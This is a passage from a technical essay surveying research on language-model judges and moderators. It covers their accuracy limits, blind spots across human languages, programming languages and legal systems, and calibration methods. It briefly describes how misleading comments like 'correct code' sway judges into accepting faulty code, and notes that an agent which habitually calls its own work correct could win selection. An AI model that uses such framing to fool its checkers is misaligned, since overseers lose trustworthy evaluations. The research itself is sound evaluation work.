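| Facts | Claude Sonnet | 0.567 | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Facts | Claude Haiku | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science | Claude Sonnet | 0.626 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science | Claude Haiku | 0.540 | 0.694 | 0.794 |

An AUROC calculated over all the answers together can overstate how well a judge performs. Correct answers are more common on easy questions, so a judge that gave high marks whenever a question looked easy would beat chance without reading the answers. For mathematics and facts, Chen and colleagues therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which lowered Sonnet's AUROC on facts from 0.855 to 0.735. The lower figure is more relevant to a moderator, which has to choose between answers to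 the same question.

Four of the five results stay within the limit, but this is weaker support for the theory than it sounds, because a judge that does badly for any reason will stay within an upper limit. The mathematics result is more informative. Sonnet was barely more competent than a guesser in that subject, so under the theory it could hardly succeed as a judge, and it scored no better than chance.

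The exception is Haiku on graduate science, which scored 0.794, above the limit of 0.694. Each science question had only one answer, so the researchers couldn't remove the effect of question difficulty, which may have inflated the score. They also suggest that reading the answer's reasoning made Haiku more competent as a judge than it was when working alone. They say a competence of 0.66 would remove the discrepancy, but their formula requires 0.69.

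On facts, Haiku was more competent than Sonnet but a much worse judge, and the answers being judged were Haiku's own. Solving the formula for $\rho$ gives about 0.10 for Sonnet and 0.37 for Haiku, which matches Haiku's error rate. Haiku's score as a judge is therefore what we would expect if it repeated its own mistake every time it was wrong, but random noise in its scores could have produced the same figure.

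The researchers also tested four judges from other model families, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4-flash, had a clear blind spot in mathematics. On graduate science it answered 73% of the questions and judged usefully, with an AUROC of 0.76. On mathematics it answered 8% and scored 0.31, so it tended to prefer wrong answers to correct ones. It ran out of tokens on 75% of the mathematics questions, so the 8% partly reflects its token limit. The three smaller judges fit the theory less well. Two of them scored 0.75 and 0.77 on facts, above the limit of about 0.67 that their competence implied, though these figures aren't adjusted for question difficulty.

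Finally, Chen and colleagues let judges accept or reject changes to Haiku's instructions. On mathematics, Haiku's final score was 0.238, compared with 0.350 when changes were accepted or rejected at random. On facts, the judge with an AUROC of 0.735 never accepted a harmful change, but it rejected 44% of the helpful ones, and the final score was no better than with random choices. Each arrangement had only two or three runs, so these results are preliminary.

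### Why benchmark scores overstate competence

A developer could use a moderator's score on a public test as $c$. For Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond, that score might be 0.840, which would put the limit on its AUROC at 0.89. Chen and colleagues estimate its real competence at roughly 0.55 to 0.63, which lowers the limit to between about 0.70 and 0.75.

Most of the difference comes from how people count unfinished answers. The 0.840 covers only the questions that Sonnet finished within its token budget, and a model tends to run out of tokens on the questions it can't solve. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowers Sonnet's score to 0.626 and DeepSeek-V4-flash's from 94.8% to 73.0%. Sonnet scored 0.547 on a newer, less widely circulated set of questions in the same subjects. It may have seen some of the GPQA questions in training, or the newer questions may be harder. Working backwards through the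 formula from how well Sonnet judged gives a score of 0.602.

These estimates are rough. The last two methods give 0.353 and 0.691 for Haiku, too wide a range to be much use. A developer who wants a reliable figure for a particular field needs questions from that field with known answers, and a model's own judgements can only partly replace them. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of labelled answers needed by more than half.

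### Do judges really solve the question?

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tended to check a solution by first writing their own and then comparing the two. In the study, fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, then checked one another's solutions. On hard problems, when a checker rejected a correct solution, its own working contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. This figure is approximate because another model detected the mistakes, and it leaves most of the wrong rejections unexplained.

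Models that solved more problems were generally better checkers, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. But on hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the better solvers, so a somewhat stronger moderator may not help much on the hardest questions.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea more directly. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with reference answers, and another 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning came from an existing test. Experts marked 1,200 answers written by language models. Judge models then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which one was right and one wrong. They were given no reference answer, their own answer as a reference, or an expert's. The table shows their agreement with the experts as Cohen's kappa.

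| Judge | Had answered the question | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correctly | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrectly | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correctly | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrectly | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o judged answers poorly on questions it couldn't answer mainly because it didn't know the correct answer, rather than because the answers were hard to tell apart. When it had an expert's answer for comparison, it told them apart nearly as well as it did on questions it could answer.

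The middle column is a warning about a natural piece of advice, which is to have the moderator write its own answer before reading the panel's. This helped GPT-4o on questions that it could answer and made it worse on those it couldn't, so it would probably deepen a blind spot. (These judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer more of the questions, but there is no obvious reason why they would judge better on the ones they still get wrong.)

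### When checking is easier than solving

Checking that two numbers multiply to a given product is much easier than finding them. Chen and colleagues accept that their first assumption underrates a judge that can do similarly easy checks, such as testing the units or one step of a proof.

In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians marked 1,860 steps in three models' solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, and each model then checked its own steps. On most problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right. This is a low bar, because a checker could match that share by approving every step. Balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect ones, gives better evidence. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6% across all three models' steps, although only four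 of its own 72 solutions were fully correct. GPT-5 scored 86.5%.

A model can find mistakes in solutions to problems that it mostly can't solve, but it still seems to need some competence. The weakest checkers approved almost every step, and the ranking of checkers roughly followed their ability to solve such problems.

Asking the judge narrower questions also helps. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), a single judge that assessed whole solutions agreed poorly with human markers. Five specialised judges, one checking the final answer and four checking for particular kinds of faulty step, agreed well with them, with an F1 score of 0.93 out of 1.

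*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reports a similar effect with explanations of why a system had denied a request. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as mostly or fully correct, but these ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help the person get the request allowed from those that would not (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When the judges were asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed, AUROC rose to between 0.67 and 0.97. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since the researchers scored the judges on that second question. But the first ratings were also nearly useless for telling whether the stated reasons were true. A code moderator might similarly do better if asked which input would make the program fail than if asked whether a finding was correct.

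### Answer keys, rubrics and sources

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, to make marking more consistent. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which part of a rubric matters, using questions from Taiwanese national exams. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. On twelve questions, Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in marks that came from differences between the answers rather than between the judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither.

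Without the official answer, marks also rose by 7% of the total available, and reasoning effort began to matter. As Lin puts it, "grading turns back into answering". The judges still separated good answers from bad ones as clearly as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves. On the questions they could check only against the key, the spread of marks fell to about a third of what it had been. The solver theory implies this pattern, but no human marked the answers, so the study measures the judges' consistency more than their accuracy.

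A moderator never has the official answer, but it can have sources. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) compared the two using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer alternative to silicon cells. Software computed the correct answers from records of 45,441 devices. Six systems built on the small model Qwen3-14B answered the questions, and three judges graded their answers.

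| What the judge received | Kappa, Claude Opus 5.5 | Kappa, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 0.557 | 0.087 |
| Also the material the system had retrieved | 0.576 | 0.226 |
| Instead, the correct answer and a tolerance rule | 0.982 | 0.673 |

The retrieved material hardly helped Opus because most of it wasn't enough to answer the question. The median efficiency of hundreds of devices can't be calculated from up to eight passages from papers. Opus is one of the stronger models of late 2026, yet it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers when it had only the question and answer. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily do better, since the answers depend on data that Opus didn't have.

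Evidence did help when it showed how a system had reached its answer. One of the six systems queried the device database, and Opus accepted 46.6% of its wrong answers when it couldn't see the query logs. With the logs, Opus caught errors such as a query that calculated a mean when the question asked for a median, but it still accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers, even though the logs showed the faulty calculations.

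Where a source does settle the question, giving it to the judge can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieved three passages about home extensions and replied that the cost of adding a second floor could not be determined from them. A judge given only the reply found no error in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it identified a price range in one of them. On a larger collection of claims, access to the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. The worst judge with the source was more accurate than the best one without it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

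References have drawbacks too. Kumar and colleagues found that placing a correct reference summary beside a news article undid most of the benefit of having the article, because many different summaries are acceptable and the judge flagged harmless differences. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often failed to follow a reference answer that conflicted with what they had learned in training. The researchers had deliberately swapped in different answers, so ignoring the reference could have led to the true answer in their tests. It would do harm if the source were correct and the model's knowledge out of date.

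*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a judge that relies on its own knowledge when it is confident, and otherwise looks for evidence or gives no verdict. This seems sensible for a moderator if its confidence falls when it lacks knowledge of the subject. The moderators in the JudgeBench experiment seem to have stayed confident regardless of their accuracy, so a system might need to calibrate its moderator's confidence in each domain before using this method.

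### Reading several answers at once

A moderator has something that a judge of single answers lacks, which is several attempts at the same question. To see how much depends on what it does with them, suppose first that it ignores their reasoning. Three panel members give three different answers, one of them correct. The moderator works out its own answer, picks the panel answer that matches it, and picks at random if none does. If its wrong answers coincide with a panel member's a share $h$ of the time, it picks correctly with probability

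$$c + \frac{(1-c)(1-h)}{3}$$

A moderator with a competence of 0.3 picks the correct answer 53% of the time if its errors never match the panel's, 42% if half of them do, and 30% if they all do, which is worse than the 33% from choosing at random. So when competence is low, the moderator's accuracy depends heavily on how often it makes the same mistakes as the panel.

Real moderators do read the panel's reasoning, which breaks the theory's assumption that the judge's own answer is independent of what it is judging. Reading the reasoning can help a great deal, and probably did when Grok scored about 20 points more as a moderator than alone. The moderator can check the panel's steps and use disagreements to decide where to look. Even a wrong answer may be useful. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) argues that comparing a wrong answer with the question reveals requirements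 that the answer violates, which a model might otherwise overlook. The paper assumes that checking is easier than solving, and the perovskite results show that this can fail when the moderator lacks the relevant data.

The same reasoning can mislead a moderator, especially when it comes from a strong model. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models belong to the same family, so shared errors may explain part of the difference, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern in all three subjects. Strong models tend to build a coherent argument on an early mistake, which is harder to detect than the contradictions and obvious slips of weak models.

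Better panel members will therefore give more correct answers, but the moderator will catch fewer of their remaining errors. In one group of mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's solutions were correct 10.3 percentage points more often than those of the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the difference was only 2.5 points.

A convincing wrong answer from the panel might also mislead a moderator the way a faulty answer key would. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references that experts had altered to contain a mistake, on questions that GPT-4o could answer. The judges' agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference. A moderator has less reason to trust a panel member than an official reference, so the effect is probably smaller, but a majority that agrees on a mistake could influence it about as much. A similar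 effect may explain why DeepSeek-R1 judged less accurately after reading a panel's verdicts than it had alone.

Having panel members attach the passages or calculations behind their claims can reduce this risk, because the moderator then doesn't have to rely on its own knowledge or on how persuasive the answers are. This need not make the prompt much longer. Kumar and colleagues found that the most relevant 11% of a source let a judge catch 98% as many errors as the whole source did. But the passages have to be the right ones, since false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer when the researchers supplied a plausible but wrong document instead.

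## Weakness in particular languages, software frameworks and legal systems

A moderator that isn't given the relevant passages relies on what it learned in training, which presumably included more English than Telugu, more Python than Verilog (a language for designing computer chips) and more American law than Polish law. Blind spots follow the same pattern to some extent, but missing knowledge is only one possible cause. The moderator may also have the relevant knowledge but misread an answer in an unfamiliar language or notation, or it may apply a stricter standard in one domain than in another.

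Acceptance rates help to tell these causes apart. Suppose a judge accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, so that $a - b$ measures how well it separates them. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones in English, and 75% and 15% in Greek, it separates them equally well in both languages but is stricter in Greek. If its Greek rates were 75% and 45%, it would separate them half as well as in English, through either ignorance or misreading.

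### Human languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether a judge's verdict changes when only the language changes. They used five datasets, each with the same items in several languages, for a total of 25 languages. The datasets cover reading comprehension, mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue. Five models judged each answer as correct or incorrect and, separately, graded it from 1 to 5. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them in every language.

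Fu and Liu treated the verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. They report an average of about 0.3, but all the figures in their results average 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades.

These numbers look terrible, but they are harder to interpret than they seem. Kappa compares the observed agreement $P_o$ with the agreement $P_e$ expected by chance:

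$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that the judge accepts. When a judge accepts nearly everything, chance agreement is already close to 100%, and a few stray rejections can push kappa towards zero. Solving for $P_o$ shows how often the judge gave the same verdict on the same answer in two languages.

| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
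|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, summaries | 59.8% | 0.23 | 63% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5 had a very low kappa on reading comprehension, even though its verdict hardly ever changed with the language. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.54 on summaries, the highest in the study, and only 0.24 on mathematics, but its raw agreement was about the same on both. Llama's results are more worrying, because its verdicts in two languages differed about 40% of the time.

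Consistency across languages is also not the same as accuracy. A judge that rejected every answer in every language would be perfectly consistent and, in this test, always wrong. Since Fu and Liu used only correct answers, their results show how often a judge wrongly rejects an answer but not how often it accepts a mistake. GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct mathematics answers and Llama rejected 36%, but without knowing $b$ we can't tell whether they were too strict or failed to understand. (The 34% of summaries that GPT-4o rejected are more debatable, because a reference summary isn't necessarily a good one.)

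Judges' verdicts in other European languages agreed best with their verdicts in English. On reading comprehension, the kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. Agreement was worst in languages with less training text. On the mathematics problems, Llama's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its English ones no more than chance (kappa 0.002). The mathematics is the same in both languages, so Llama probably misread the Telugu, although a judge that accepted nearly everything in English and was much stricter in Telugu could also have a kappa near zero.

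Neither size nor multilingual training clearly helped. Qwen 2.5 did not improve steadily from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and on translations the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest. Aya Expanse, trained specifically for multilingual use, had an average kappa of 0.27 on yes-or-no verdicts, the same as the largest Qwen model. Aya has less than half as many parameters, so its training may have made up for its size. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32, while adding detailed grading rules lowered it. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

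Researchers can find such weaknesses by comparing a judge with people who know the language, but they often don't. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges for several languages or for low-resource ones (those with little available data). In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known labels in at least one language. Eight papers reported no check, including three that used judges on text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yorùbá. Ten papers used only GPT models as judges.

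Even the count of 23 is generous, because one team built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English. The review concludes that validation is still mostly done for English only, though its main text doesn't give the number of papers that validated only in English. It also cites Hada and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A test that contains only correct answers, like Fu and Liu's, can't detect this leniency.

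### Code comments outside English

Programmers often comment their code in their own language, so a moderator reviewing it may have to understand both Polish and Java. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on such comments in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*. Five small models wrote 12,500 code comments in English, Dutch, Polish, Greek and Chinese. Human experts labelled each comment as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and eight judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, then did the same.

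Each judge received all five models' comments on a piece of code together, which is closer to a moderator's task than judging each comment separately. It also received the programmer's original comment, an advantage a moderator wouldn't have.

The best judges reached a kappa of 0.6 to 0.8 with the experts, but none reached 0.3 in Chinese. Chinese is not a low-resource language, so the total amount of text in a language is a poor predictor of how well a model will judge in it. Code with Chinese comments may be rare in training data even though Chinese prose is plentiful. The comments were also much worse in Chinese (one model's were correct 81% of the time in English and 11% in Chinese), which could itself have affected kappa.

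The judges' strictness varied between languages. In English they were harsher than the experts, who often found a comment at least partly correct when a judge had called it incorrect. In the other languages they were more lenient, and more of the comments they accepted were wrong. They were also bad at identifying mistakes in the language itself, which were up to 15 times as frequent in the model-written comments outside English. A moderator with these biases would drop good material in English and let bad material through in Polish, and the two errors could partly cancel out in an average across languages.

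When Katzy and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-235B to reason step by step, it returned correctly formatted but empty verdicts more than 60% of the time in Polish and more than 80% in Dutch. This did not happen with other prompts. A code-review system that treated an empty list of errors as a clean result would tell the programmer that nothing was wrong, even though the model had not judged the code.

### Java, Python and other popular languages

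Judges' accuracy seems to differ fairly little between popular programming languages. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave judges correct and incorrect solutions to problems from beginner programming contests, with no tests or reference solutions. The table shows the average of each judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect solutions, so guessing would score 50%.

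| Judge | C++ | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 73.9% | 74.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.0% | 71.6% | 77.0% | 69.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.3% | 72.5% | 73.3% | 70.1% |

All three judges did best in Java and worst in JavaScript, but the two scores were never more than eight points apart. The judges differed far more in strictness. GPT-4o accepted 84% to 90% of the correct solutions, depending on the language, while Claude accepted 62% to 67%.

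*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found a bigger difference between Java and Python. Eight models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, and the researchers ran tests to establish which worked. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the faulty ones, compared with 46% of the correct Python functions and 35% of the faulty ones.

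GPT-4-turbo was therefore stricter in Python, and also only half as good at separating correct functions from faulty ones ($a - b$ was 11 points, against 22 in Java). Python is one of the most widely used programming languages, so a shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation. The two sets contained different tasks, so the Python functions may have been harder to judge.

GPT-4-turbo's verdicts were also less stable for Python than for Java. The researchers took correct functions that the model had accepted and rewrote them without changing how the code behaved, for example by renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

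*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by having six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short Python programs and their Java translations. When asked only for a verdict, they rejected 5.5% of the correct Python programs and 14.5% of the correct Java ones.

The models' judgments of the Java programs may have been more accurate than the answer key, which could explain their apparent weakness in Java. At least 28 of the 164 Java programs labelled correct were defective. Many had faults that the Python versions didn't, such as calculations that exceeded the largest number Java could store. If each model rejected about 16 of those 28 programs on average, that would account for the whole gap between Java and Python, assuming the Python figure is right.

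Across all of Farrag's programs, correcting the labels reduced the average share of correct programs that were rejected from 10.6% to 3.7%. The corrected figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected.

### Verilog and the cost of strictness

Verilog is less familiar to most programmers, and reviewing it requires attention to clock timing and to the number of bits in each signal. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of Verilog modules, with one module in each pair meeting its specification and the other failing to. The models saw one module at a time and could not run it. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules that the models rejected ranged from 2% to 59%.

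These are the results for five of the models. The last column shows the share of each model's flags that would be correct if 10% of modules were faulty.

| Model | Faulty modules missed | Correct modules rejected | Justified complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 16% |
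| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 17% |

In moderated code review, a judge that is too strict about code may be too lenient about bug reports, because it tends to classify code as faulty. If GPT-5.4 moderated Verilog reviews with this bias, it would keep nearly all the true reports but also confirm many false alarms. The same bias would make it reject correct work if it were checking competing modules written by the panel members.

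Mahmud describes three recurring reasons for the wrong rejections. Models misapplied Verilog's rules, such as those on a result's bit width. They also invented requirements that weren't in the specification and rejected legal constructs from SystemVerilog, a newer standard that extends Verilog. The invented requirements suggest that the models judged too strictly, while the other mistakes suggest gaps in their knowledge of the language.

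But some of the models could judge better than their verdicts suggested. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first and the reason second. Reversing that order raised the accuracy of three models by eight points on average. In 15 responses to the original prompt, the explanation contradicted the verdict. Gemma 4, for example, approved a module and then explained that the module performed the wrong logical operation. A developer whose moderator seems too harsh in some language should try reversing the order before concluding that the moderator lacks knowledge of the language.

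Repeating the question didn't help. When Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each module, each model gave the same verdict all five times for 93% to 94% of the modules, and taking the majority didn't improve accuracy. Stated confidence was sometimes useless too. Gemma 4 reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts, although it got 21% of them wrong.

Verilog isn't a blind spot for every model. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct Verilog modules, compared with 10.8% of Farrag's Python and Java programs before the labels were corrected. The tasks in the two studies weren't matched, and Haiku may have seen many of those modules in training. Still, a language's popularity doesn't determine how well a particular model judges code in it.

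Mahmud also found an apparent blind spot that was caused by an error in the test. Most of the models seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all these misses involved three modules with correct logic that failed only because of artificial delays in the simulation. As with Farrag's Java programs, anyone who finds a domain where a moderator does unusually badly should check the answer key first.

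### How code looks

Moon and colleagues also changed how code looked without changing what it did, and this affected the judges' verdicts in every language they tested. Adding comments that misdescribed the task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct Java solutions from 87% to 60%. Adding the comment "correct code" raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate for correct C++ solutions from 65% to 82%, but it also raised the rate for incorrect ones from 21% to 37%.

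Replacing variable names with random letters made all three judges in the table above accept more of the incorrect solutions in all four languages. Claude's acceptance rate for incorrect C++ solutions rose by 12.6 points, three times as much as its rate for correct ones. A moderator might likewise be too lenient with code from a framework it doesn't know, because the names in that code are unfamiliar.

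These results matter most for selection among coding agents, as in Cursor's feature. An agent that habitually describes its own work as correct could have an advantage over one that doesn't. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the effect, and the judges in this study could not run code.

### Libraries that changed after training

Software libraries and frameworks change frequently, so what a model learned about them in training can become outdated. Suppose a library renames a function after the moderator's training ends. One panel member looks up the current documentation and uses the new name, while the other three use the old name, which no longer works. Because language models often invent functions, the moderator treats the new name as an invention. The majority seems to confirm this, so the moderator rejects the only answer that works.

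An outdated moderator can do worse than one that has no information about the library. The uninformed moderator might guess or look for evidence, but the outdated one has a definite wrong answer that matches three of the panel's. In the judge-as-solver formula, its competence is close to zero and its mistakes coincide with the panel's, so it will tend to rank wrong answers above the correct one. Its confidence may also be high because its answer used to be right. This is more likely to happen when a company updates the panel members but keeps an old moderator.

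None of these code studies sorts its results by library version, so they can't show how often this happens. Some of the errors they report look similar. The models that rejected legal SystemVerilog constructs were applying the rules of an older standard to newer code. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of wrong verdicts by all eight models and found cases where a judge objected to a function because its definition wasn't provided, although the function belonged to Java's standard library. About a third of the wrongly accepted functions in the sample involved missing context, such as the need to use a particular object from the surrounding project.

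A moderator could settle many of these disputes by running the code with the current version of the library, but it has to run the program under review. In one of Farrag's experiments, a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra could execute code while it reviewed 300 Python programs. It used commands in 171 of the reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own corrected version of the program. It rejected 18% of the programs labelled correct.

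If a function has been renamed, even this habit might help, because the moderator would replace the new name with the old one, run the code and see it fail. But if the test machine still had the old version of the library, the code would run and seem to confirm the moderator's mistake. Here too it would help if the correct panel member attached its source, in this case the documentation page and version number.

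### Legal systems

A legal answer that is correct in one country can be wrong in another, whereas a correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct when translated. Suppose one country allows ten days for an appeal and another allows thirty. Asked about the first country, a moderator trained mostly on text about the second may reject the only panel member's answer that correctly gives ten days. General knowledge of law could make this worse, because it supplies a plausible rule from the wrong system. Legislatures also change the law, so a moderator's legal knowledge can be out of date, just as its knowledge of code can.

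In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues tested three models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions about the law and a two-hour written part in which candidates analyse a case and draft a judgment. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. The researchers also built a system that retrieved relevant legal texts for the models.

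The models did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, but none of them passed the written part. The official examining committee graded the models' written judgments, and its assessments often differed from those of a model acting as judge. According to Karp and colleagues, such a judge usually compares each text with a reference answer, which a moderator wouldn't have.

In the study, the models invented material, cited legal provisions incorrectly and argued poorly. A moderator may well share these weaknesses. Incorrect citations are especially easy to miss because they look the same as correct ones until someone checks them.

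The contrast between the two parts of the exam also suggests that a multiple-choice test is a bad way to choose a legal moderator. Karp and colleagues describe a similar split in earlier research on the Brazilian bar exam, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but wrote legal documents that specialists judged incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient. The Colombian test on which one model scored 90.5% was also multiple-choice, so that score may be a poor guide to how well the model would weigh conflicting legal arguments.

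The Polish study doesn't show that models judge Polish law worse than other law. The models' disagreement with the exam committee could come from the Polish language, Polish law or the general difficulty of grading legal writing, and the study has no matching exam from another country for comparison. Human examiners also disagree about legal writing, so some disagreement with a single committee would be normal. To separate the effect of the law from that of the language, researchers could ask questions in English about the same facts under Polish and American law, and have lawyers from each country grade the answers.

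### Testing moderators directly

Most of these studies tested judges that looked at one answer at a time, so their results may not carry over to moderators. A moderator could do better because being too strict in Greek, for example, may not matter if it only has to pick the best of several Greek answers. Mahmud's results partly support this. Most of the models did better when they saw both modules in a pair and had to say which one met the specification than when they judged the modules separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct module in both orders for 98% of the pairs.

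Choosing between two modules was easier than moderation, because one of the two was always correct. Some models' choices also depended on the order of the modules. Llama 3.3 changed its choice in 20 of the 114 pairs when the modules swapped places. A moderator's strictness would still matter when it decides separately whether to keep each bug report or each claim in a research report.

The panel's reasoning could also help a moderator that lacks information about a Polish rule if one member's answer quotes the statute. It could mislead the moderator if three members' answers confidently give the same outdated rule.

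To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could prepare sets of panel answers in which only one member is right, translate each set into several languages, and count how often the same moderator keeps the correct answer in each language. The answers need to be fixed because panel members may also write worse answers in Telugu than in English, and a test that had them write new answers in each language would mix up their weakness with the moderator's. The researchers would also need sets in which the lone dissenter is wrong, since otherwise a moderator that always sided with the minority would get a perfect score.

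The same design would work for software and law. For software, one group of questions could cover library changes made before the moderator's training cutoff, and another could cover similar changes made after it. For law, the questions could keep the facts the same and vary the country, with local lawyers supplying the correct answers. Developers would need such figures to choose a moderator for each domain.

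Such a test would need only 200 sets in each language to distinguish a difference of about ten points from chance, assuming the moderator keeps about half of the correct minority answers. Fewer might be enough because the sets are translations of one another. The English versions would also help identify the cause. If the moderator keeps a correct answer in English but drops it in Telugu, it has either misread the Telugu or applied a different standard, and the sets with a wrong dissenter would help show which. If it drops the answer in both languages, it probably lacks information about the subject.

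## Recalibrating the moderator and weighting the panel

Labelled cases from a domain can help correct a moderator as well as test it. Recalibration converts the moderator's stated confidence into the accuracy it has shown on such cases, leaving the answer unchanged. Weighting gives more influence to the panel members with better records, which can change the answer. Neither method requires retraining a model.

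### Temperature and Platt scaling

Both common methods of recalibration work on the logarithm of the odds, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the stated confidence. *Temperature scaling* divides it by a constant $T$ and converts the result back into a probability with the function $\sigma$:

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

Dividing the moderator's log-odds by $T$ pulls every probability towards 50% if $T$ is above 1 and pushes it away if $T$ is below 1. Dividing by 3 is the same as taking the cube root of the odds. A stated 0.985 is about 64 to 1, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so $T = 3$ turns 0.985 into 0.8. This exactly corrects a moderator that counted three copies of one opinion as independent. But it would also turn 0.985 into 0.8 when the three opinions really were independent and 0.985 was correct.

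*Platt scaling* has two constants:

$$g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\bigr)$$

Here $a$ replaces $1/T$, and $b$ shifts every score up or down. Temperature scaling always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a strict moderator that gives 50% to claims that are true 80% of the time. Platt scaling with $b = \ln 4$ raises that 50% to 80%. In both methods, a program picks the constants that give the highest probability to the actual outcomes in the labelled cases.

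Neither method changes the ranking of answers, because both formulas are increasing functions of $s$ when $T$ and $a$ are positive. But separate corrections for separate domains can change the order between domains. If legal claims need $T = 3$ and claims about code need no correction, a legal claim scored at 0.985 drops to 0.8 and falls below a bug report at 0.9. Reordering is useful in a report that lists both kinds of problem, but it doesn't help the moderator choose between two legal answers.

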